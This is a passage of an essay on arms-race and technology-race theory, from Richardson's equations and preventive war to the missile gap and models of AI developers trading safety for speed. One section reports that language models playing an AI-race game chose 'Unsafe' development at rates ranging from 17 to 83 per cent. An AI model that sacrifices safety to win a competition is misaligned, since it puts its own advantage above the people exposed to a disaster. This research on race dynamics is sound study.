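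Suppose B acquires one extra unit of arms. A then adds k/α units, the point at which the extra cost balances the extra fear. B responds to each of those by adding l/β units, or kl/(αβ) in all. If kl/(αβ) is less than one, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the build-up levels off. If it is more than one, each round is larger and the build-up never ends. The arms levels are therefore stable if the two states' combined restraint from cost, αβ, is greater than their combined response to fear, kl.

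If two identical states each have a cost coefficient of 1 and a grievance of 1, their arms stop growing when kx − x + 1 = 0, so they settle at x = 1/(1 − k).

| Reaction coefficient (k) | Level at which each side's arms settle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | None: arms grow without limit |

At 0.9, nine-tenths of each side's arms exist only because the two states react to each other. Close to the limit, a small increase in fear, from 0.9 to 0.99, raises arms tenfold, even though neither side has a new grievance.

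Even contented states can get into an arms race. In Richardson's model, if each side has a grievance of −1 and a reaction coefficient of 1.2, the balance point is 5. Their arms dwindle if both start with 4 but grow without limit if both start with 6, even though neither wants anything from the other. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggression is defensiveness of this kind.

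Richardson also tried a version in which each state reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. This version is always stable, because a state stops reacting once it has caught up. But two states can't both have superiority, so if each wants 20 per cent more than the other has, and reacts strongly enough, the race again escalates without limit. Britain had a policy of this kind before the First World War, when it aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

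### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. He assumed the two alliances had the same coefficients, which let him add the equations and work with total spending. He also subtracted a fixed allowance for trade, which he treated as a measure of good will. In the best fit, this allowance, adjusted for grievances, was about £195 million.

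| Year | Defence spending of the four countries (£ million) | Excess over £195 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 94.0 |

Spending above £195 million slightly more than doubled each year, as expected in an unstable race. Richardson concluded that good will would have just offset £195 million of spending, and that the four countries started the race by spending slightly more.

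The fit is very close, but it is a straight line through only four points, one for each yearly change. Any process that makes total spending grow exponentially would fit about as well. For example, generals and arms makers in each country might have pushed spending up while paying little attention to other countries. Germany accounted for more than half of the increase in the final year, and the totals can't show what Germany was reacting to.

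Smith thinks the model's vagueness is both its strength and its weakness. "Arms" could mean money, warheads or even hostility, and the time period could be months or centuries, so a researcher can keep trying versions until one fits. Surveys of this research have found little evidence of stable equations. India and Pakistan looked like a good fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

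The equations also do not include a decision to go to war. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He said his model described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". It shows how fear can reinforce itself, but it is poor at predicting how much a particular country will spend or whether it will fight.

### The security dilemma

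People who stop to think can still end up racing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that this can happen because many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain and Germany, for example, each had reason to fear the other's navy. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, observed that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin.

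Jervis thought the strongest cause of the security dilemma was the fear of holding back while the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what its rival does before responding. The scientists who opposed the superbomb in 1949 believed the United States had that time. Anyone who believes a lead of a few months is decisive will think they must act on the first ambiguous sign.

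The remedy depends on whether the race is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will too, so inspection can be enough. Breaking one large commitment into many small ones also helps, because each side can check the other's conduct before going further and loses little if the other cheats. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, confidence in the other side doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, so the two sides have to change the payoffs, for instance by ensuring they would detect cheating early enough to deny the cheat any advantage. Small steps can help here too, unless the last step of the race is worth more than all the earlier ones.

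Two states often can't tell which game they are playing, because a government that means to cheat will make the same promises as one that does not. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), doubts that two states in a pure stag hunt would have much trouble, since they could talk to each other. But Jervis argues that real governments face difficulties that the hunters do not. Leaders can't bind their successors, and many officials don't realize that others fear them. In 1949 Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the NATO treaty, a view that made any Soviet objection look like an admission of guilt.

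Officials can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and recommended that Britain build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

But a government can worry too much about frightening its rival. Jervis notes that the British in the 1930s, partly because of how they thought the First World War had started, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances they could satisfy. This policy would have suited an insecure Germany but was disastrous against the Germany they faced.

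### War before anyone is ahead

The fear of losing a race can also lead to preventive war. Fearon asks why this would ever be rational. War destroys things both sides value, so there should always be a peaceful bargain that both would prefer. They may fail to reach it because each side hides its strength and exaggerates its resolve, or because a side that is getting stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength later.

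*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a condition for this kind of war. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1 a year, such as the income from a territory. A would have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war today but will have a 70 per cent chance next year. A war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of the value, and the winner would take the rest.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48 a year. If it waits, A could expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year, from a war, so B would have to concede at least that much and keep at most 0.44. B therefore does better by attacking. A permanent even split would give both sides more than a war today, but A would abandon it next year, when it could get 0.56 by fighting.

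In general, if Δ is the expected shift in A's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war destroys, B will attack when

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If war destroyed 25 per cent of the value, the left side would be 0.225, which is less than 0.25, so B would wait. The condition assumes that both states care about the distant future nearly as much as the present. If they cared much less about it, A might be able to prevent war with a large concession this year.

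Fear of a decisive lead can start a war even if nobody holds one. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, but B expects A's new weapon to make A certain to win. A's chance of winning would then shift by 0.5, and B will attack now unless war would destroy at least a third of the value at stake. B may attack even if it isn't sure that the weapon will work. If war would destroy only 10 per cent of the value, B will attack if it thinks the weapon has more than about a 22 per cent chance of working, so it may fight a war to prevent a lead that A would never have gained.

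If war would destroy half the value or more, no shift is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition. This is somewhat reassuring for rivals that can devastate each other, but it depends on who sets the terms of the peace. In Powell's model, the declining side makes the offers, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands and takes those savings. Under Fearon's rule, if war would destroy 20 per cent of the value, a rise in A's chance of winning from 40 to 45 per cent would be enough for war, because B could expect 0.48 of the original value from fighting now and 0.44 from waiting. The danger therefore depends on how harshly B expects A to behave, as well as how far ahead it expects A to get.

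Fearon argues that a declining state may attack even if it does not fear being attacked, because it dreads the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise of restraint would have been worthless because Austria could not have enforced it once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this worry made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

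A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem over days instead of years, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike. By Powell's reasoning, if war destroys 20 per cent of the value of what is at stake, peace breaks down when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. European leaders in 1914 believed that attacking first gave a very large advantage, yet their countries had the same weapons before that July and were at peace.

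Small shifts in power rarely provoke an attack unless they cross an important threshold. The political scientist Jack Levy says the clearest case is a state getting nuclear weapons, and cites Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian site in 2007. Both times, Israel expected a large shift in power and could try to prevent it with a single air raid, so d was small.

Secrecy adds to the danger. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if rivals can see a state arming, the threat of preventive war deters it from doing so. If it can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish before its rivals find out, and they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is a plausible example of such an attack. American leaders justified it mainly by the danger of Iraqi nuclear and other weapons, but their forces found no active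 nuclear programme.

The Americans who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many atomic bombs reasoned in much the same way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* extends Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a former American official's list of options, including sabotage and missile strikes.

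### Rivals who were not racing

All these calculations depend on a government's beliefs about its rival, and some of those beliefs have been badly wrong. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, points out that the United States began both its atomic bomb project and its missile build-up of the late 1950s out of a mistaken fear of being second.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for years because he saw it could lead to a bomb. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, he feared Germany would build one first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. In its most expensive year, the programme took about 0.4 per cent of American economic output.

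German officials decided in 1942 not to try to build an atomic bomb. Their physicists thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials. The Americans had a working reactor that December, and the Germans never got one to sustain a chain reaction. For most of the Manhattan Project, then, the United States had no competitor. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos. No other scientist resigned for that reason, and the authorities threatened to deport Rotblat if he told his colleagues why he was leaving.

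The fear of a "missile gap" began in 1957, when Moscow announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile (Parkinson and Potter, *Closing the Missile Gap*, 1975). The United States relied on bombers at a limited number of bases. According to a 1960 joint intelligence estimate, published by the State Department, Soviet missiles could severely damage most of those bases in a single salvo by about mid-1961 under the fastest programme considered. The Soviet Union might then have been able to disarm the United States, which would have made its lead in deployed missiles decisive.

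Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter such an attack. He and a colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. The table shows how the estimates of Soviet strength changed.

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, 1959 | 140–200 |
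| Air Force, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Ellsberg's later account | 4 |

The forecasts from 1960 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The Air Force, which would get most of the money for new bombers and missiles, gave the highest figure. As late as September 1961, according to another document that the State Department published, opinions within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" launchers to 125. The final drop came after new information that, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), provided a much firmer basis for judgement. By Ellsberg's account, the United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles at the time, so it was ahead by ten to one.

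The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistaken belief in a Soviet missile lead by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He may have meant to frighten the Americans into caution, but he gave them a reason to build more. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, made clear in a speech that the American government knew it was ahead. A year later the Soviets put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly, many historians think, to make up for their lack of long-range ones. American fear of a Soviet lead that didn't exist had helped to produce an American lead, and Soviet fear of that lead contributed to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

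The Soviets made a similar mistake about biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, but the Soviets assumed the Americans were cheating and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### How much the mistaken races prove

Belfield thinks the scientists' fear of Germany may have brought the atomic bomb forward by about a decade, and that the missile gap brought American missiles forward by about five years. The bomb figure is a guess about a world without the Manhattan Project, but a reasonable one, since no other country had a serious programme during the war. The missile figure is probably too high. The United States had already tried to launch an intercontinental missile in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet test, so the gap can only have sped up an existing programme.

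Belfield and Christian Ruhl, in *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, warn against "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up that does not suit a state's situation. But they chose their cases to illustrate a danger, so the cases can't show how often fears of a race are mistaken. Other fears were justified. Germany rearmed in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union was working on atomic and hydrogen bombs in the 1940s. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb years earlier than American intelligence had thought likely.

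Even the missile gap was partly an error about timing. In 1960 the CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 400 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force forecast 700 and the Army and Navy 200. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of working launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120, well below every forecast but many times the number in 1961.

Fear of falling behind can be reasonable even when it is mistaken. In 1939 Szilard knew that German scientists had discovered fission and that Hitler wanted to conquer Europe, but he could not know what the German government would decide three years later. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start. Continuing after better information arrived is harder to defend. Work at Los Alamos went on after the German threat had gone, with Japan as the new target, and the United States kept building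 missiles after 1961 until it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles alone in 1967.

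## Does a narrow lead make developers neglect safety?

Fear of a rival can make a state build more weapons than it needs, as it did during the missile gap. It can also make a developer less careful. Safety work takes people and time away from finishing the technology, and a developer with a rival close behind has little time to spare.

In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Later calculations made this look very unlikely, and the Americans went ahead with their first test in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) attributes the decision to test partly to fear of a German bomb, although Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

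### How a lead pays for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this worry mathematically as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it fails, it causes a disaster that hits every team, so if the winner's safety is 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

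A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival succeeds instead. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, while at 1, or full enmity, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Taking full precautions instead of none lowers a team's score by one point, so a lead of 0.1 is a tenth of that reduction. If full precautions would delay a project by ten months and progress is steady, a lead of 0.1 is one month. A one-month lead would be comfortable if full precautions delayed the project by only two weeks.

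Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success is then about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

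The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, which is s = Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. At full enmity (e = 1), its safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.5 means a 50 per cent chance. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows full safety. Halving the enmity therefore helps as much as doubling the lead.

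In this model, a leader can use some of its lead for safety, as Aschenbrenner suggests. At full enmity, the leader uses all of its lead this way and the follower takes no precautions, but a narrow lead allows the leader very little safety work.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when the teams know less. They assumed each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A large µ means skill matters much more than carelessness. The examples below use two teams, full enmity and a µ of 2.

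In the no-information case, neither team knows even its own capability, so both choose the same level of safety and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se, so it gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(2e), which is 1 in the example, so both teams take full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero.

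With private information, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's. A strong team will probably win anyway, so reducing safety mostly makes its win more dangerous. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Balancing the added danger against the better chance of winning, as before, gives the condition se/(1 − s′) = x, where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/(1 + e), or half the team's capability in the example. The stronger team always wins, and the higher of two capabilities between 0 and 2 is 4/3 on average, so the winner's average safety is 2/3 and the risk is 33 per cent. For n teams the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(ne − e + 1)), as long as µ is no more than ne − e + 1.

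When all information is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, Δ. The probability density of Δ is (2 − Δ)/2, so smaller leads are more likely. Weighting the risk, 1 − Δ, by this density and integrating over leads from 0 to 1 gives an overall risk of 5/12, or 42 per cent. Leads larger than 1 add no risk because the leader can then be fully safe.

The table gives the results of the same formulas for other spreads of capability.

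| Capabilities range from 0 to | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Going from private to public information makes some races safer and others much more dangerous.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
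| 0.6 and 0.5 | 70% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |

Two strong teams that don't know each other's capability both expect to win, so they are careful. If they learn that they are nearly level, they abandon their precautions. With private information, the risk exceeds 50 per cent only when both capabilities are below 1, which happens a quarter of the time. With public information, it exceeds 50 per cent whenever the lead is below 0.5, which happens 44 per cent of the time. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so the harm from public information grows relative to the total risk.

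But even in this model, public information sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That case is a less accurate description of companies that publish their models' test scores.

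Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams in the main example, the risk is 60 per cent with no information and 67 per cent in both other cases. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. The average gap between the best two teams also shrinks, from 0.67 to 0.33.

### When luck helps to decide the winner

In the 2013 model, the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with a logistic contest function, in which a higher score improves a state's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The function's "decisiveness", m, is the inverse of σ, the uncertainty of the race, so luck matters less when m is higher.

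In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only if m, which sets how much a lead counts, is above about 6. When m is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 65 per cent of the time, and a state with a 0.5 lead wins 95 per cent of the time. So public information can make a race safer even when a lead strongly affects who wins.

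The reason is that rivals who know they are level quickly stop finding it worthwhile to cut corners as luck matters more and m falls. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises such a state's chance of winning by m/4 percentage points, which is 25 points when m is 100, 1.5 points when m is 6 and a quarter of a point when m is 1. States that don't know each other's strength change their behavior more slowly, because a weak one still hopes that its rival is weak too. Public information still has the advantage of showing some states that they are too far apart to compete.

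The threshold of 6 is specific to this example, and other values would give a different threshold. With the example's enmity and spread of capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck give a risk of 49.5 per cent, whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also proved that, with private information or none, the risk never falls as the race becomes more decisive. With public information, they proved only that the risk is higher in a race without luck than in one decided almost entirely by luck. A narrow lead therefore threatens safety mainly when small differences decide who wins, or when the developers believe they do. A government that tells its scientists a month's delay means defeat gives them a reason to skip tests, even if the claim is false.

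In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing laboratory's virus can also escape. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and found that the risk rises as those precautions matter more, because each side's precautions slow only itself while its rival shares the benefit. In the two-team example with no information, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent if both sides' precautions matter equally.

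They illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviets launched Sputnik publicly, and the Americans hurried to catch up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no race. These cases fit the idea that public progress provokes rivals, but they are mostly about speed rather than safety. The failed American launch of December 1957 endangered nobody abroad, so it is poor evidence on whether states in a close race accept a higher risk of a shared disaster.

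### When developers can wait

In both of these models somebody always builds the technology, but Stafford and colleagues gave states the option of waiting. Their model has two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or do nothing. States have a reason to wait because the technology is perfectly safe at the highest level of knowledge.

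This option can make safety research backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, one state is ahead and each attempt to deploy a state's most powerful version carries some chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20 per cent, both states wait. If it is below about 17 per cent, both deploy at once. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would make each attempt safer but increase the total risk, because both states would deploy instead of waiting. Lowering it from 16 to 5 per cent would reduce the total risk, because both would deploy either way.

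Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It matters less between bitter enemies, who are already more willing to deploy a dangerous technology and so have less caution to give up. It is a reason to make large safety improvements, or to share small ones carefully, but not a good reason to oppose safety research in general. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured the thresholds for a real technology.

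They also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, the reverse of the 2013 result. In one of their examples, a state that deploys the best version it can make runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster, but if it learns more first, it can deploy something equally powerful at a 1 per cent risk. A follower that hates its rival and has a fair chance of winning with what it already has won't wait to learn. If it catches up, it can be careful. But if enmity is moderate or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower holds back while it is behind, and the race gets more dangerous when it draws level.

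The results differ because the models give a follower different options. In the 2013 model, a follower can make up a deficit only by cutting safety, and if the deficit is large enough it can't catch up at all. In the model with waiting, a follower can still win with inferior technology, and knowledge makes a given level of power safer. If the model with waiting is closer to the truth, slowing down a rival could increase the danger by leaving it desperate but still able to win. Slowing it down so much that it gave up would reduce the danger.

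### Dividing the same resources among more firms

Splitting an industry into more companies is another way to narrow the leads within it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms raises the share the industry spends on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

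Here the number of firms grows while the total stock of chips and researchers stays the same, whereas a team added in the model of Armstrong and colleagues brings its own capability. The result supports mergers more directly than keeping new money out. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that extra resources can help when there are few competitors, because each has room to work on safety as well as speed.

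When more than a certain number of firms are competing, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it builds AGI. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that two firms are racing, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the other, that each firm loses 100 in a disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to the winner, so both firms would prefer that nobody built it. But if a firm's rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −20, while joining the race and winning half the time is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16, so the firm joins. It would still join if doing so raised the chance of disaster to 23 per cent.

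All of these models rest on the assumption that safety work slows development. Some of it surely does, since a company that spends three months testing a finished system releases it three months later. But work that makes a system more reliable may also make it more useful, and a company with a reputation for accidents may lose customers, staff or its licence. The stronger these effects are, the less a narrow lead should make developers neglect safety.

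### People playing at an AI race

An experiment can test whether people cut corners when a rival is close. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them up as rival companies and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

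Unsafe also paid slightly more in every round, but a winner who had chosen it could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen it. Losers did not face this risk.

The experimenters registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but players chose it about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. They also expected players' general taste for risk to predict their choices, but the gambles players had picked in an earlier task did not predict how they raced.

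Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. This group chose Unsafe more often, 64 per cent of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant in simple comparisons and not significant in their main regressions. The groups also differed in other ways, with South Africans making up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group and only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

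The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the rules give the whole prize to the player who finishes ahead, even by half a step. In a nine-round race in the 90 per cent group, against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead, with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect to earn about 99 units.

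Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, the odds rose by only a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

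The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the simplest regression that included race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the most detailed regression, the effect of a lead depended on the previous round. Each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter if both players had just chosen Safe, but raised them by nearly a fifth if the player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe. The decrease in odds was barely significant, and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first move.

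The effect of being behind is also hard to separate from the effect of facing a careless rival. A player in this game can fall behind only if the opponent has chosen Unsafe more often, so a player who then chooses Unsafe may be trying to catch up or may be retaliating. Randomly assigned head starts would have separated the two effects, but the game had none.

### Language models in the same race

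A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reported how language models played the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

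Although the averages were similar, people varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of strategies. The models also reacted to different things. When Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each choice, the opponent's last move carried about half the weight for people and for Claude Sonnet 5. The gap in the race mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models.

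In races among three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, which is consistent with the idea that falling behind leads to carelessness. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the model chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time regardless of its position.

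These results may reflect wording more than strategy. Pham and colleagues tested in detail whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. A player needs to know who is ahead to respond sensibly to being behind. Qwen was not one of the seven models compared with people. Those models may have understood much more, but a plausible sequence of moves would not prove that they did.

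### From games to states and firms

In role-played crises, participants act as ministers or company heads and can bargain, make threats or break promises, which a choice between two buttons doesn't allow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons about AI races from such exercises in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025). Role-play is good for finding moves that the designers of a mathematical model did not think of, but it is poor at measuring how much a narrow lead matters, because so much else changes from one session to the next. The organizers also have to decide how quickly AI improves and what a lead is worth, and players have good reason to hurry if the first company to finish becomes all-powerful.

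The experiment with human players has the opposite strengths. Everyone faced the same rules, and there were enough players to reveal habits such as copying a careless rival. But the players risked only a few pounds of their own winnings, whereas in the models, including Armstrong and colleagues', a disaster also hits the rival and everyone else. People might be more careful if they could hurt others, or less careful because they would not bear all the harm themselves.

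States and firms also differ from two strangers online. A government has safety officials who can object and rivals it will face again, and a company has lawyers, insurers and regulators. These can slow down a reckless leader, but they can also make matters worse, for example if each department in a ministry assumes that another has checked the risks. Companies could plausibly copy each other, as Fernández Domingos and Han found in their experiment, since a manager who sees a competitor skip a test and suffer no harm will find it harder to defend the time spent on testing. But the experiment can't show how often companies do this.

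A better experiment would randomly assign head starts of different sizes and make a disaster harm both players. For companies, the most useful evidence would be records of how long each tested its systems before release, and whether it shortened testing when a rival caught up.

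## Can rivals that are nearly level slow down together?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take this exchange as a sign that each company wants to slow down only if its rivals do. A developer that slows down alone can spend only as much time on safety as its lead allows. Slowing down together would remove this limit and make a narrow lead much less dangerous.

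### Companies that can watch each other

In September 2026, the same month Amodei called for "pacing" the frontier of AI, Fudenberg and Koh published their model of whether two companies would slow down without a government making them. At each moment, each company chooses a speed between zero and full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the most advanced AI that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant fraction g of full speed. A disaster can happen at any time, but only while the leader is above the threshold. It would permanently end both companies' profits.

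The outcome depends on the hazard rate above the threshold. Suppose this rate is constant and g is one half. Suppose also that a company's profits grow by 40 per cent a year from its own full-speed progress and shrink by 30 per cent a year from its rival's. If both race, each company's profits grow by 10 per cent a year. If both slow down to the speed of safety, each loses half of that growth, or 5 percentage points a year. A company that slows down alone loses half of the 40 per cent growth from its own progress, or 20 percentage points a year.

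These two costs are the cutoffs in the model. If the hazard rate is below 5 per cent a year, pacing costs more than the risk it removes, so the companies race. If it is above 20 per cent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so only pacing is stable. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both Nash equilibria, as in a stag hunt, and both companies would prefer pacing. In general, the cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the effect of a company's own progress on its profits and β is the effect of its rival's. Faster safety research (a higher g) lowers both cutoffs, to 1 and 4 per cent if g is 0.9.

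Pacing doesn't require the companies to start level. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. In one of their examples, which uses different numbers, the leader starts at the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and the follower starts with 0.10. For each unit of its starting profits, the leader can expect about 0.37 from waiting and 0.345 from racing, so it waits. But if the follower were going to keep racing after catching up, the leader could expect only 0.34 from waiting and would race at once.

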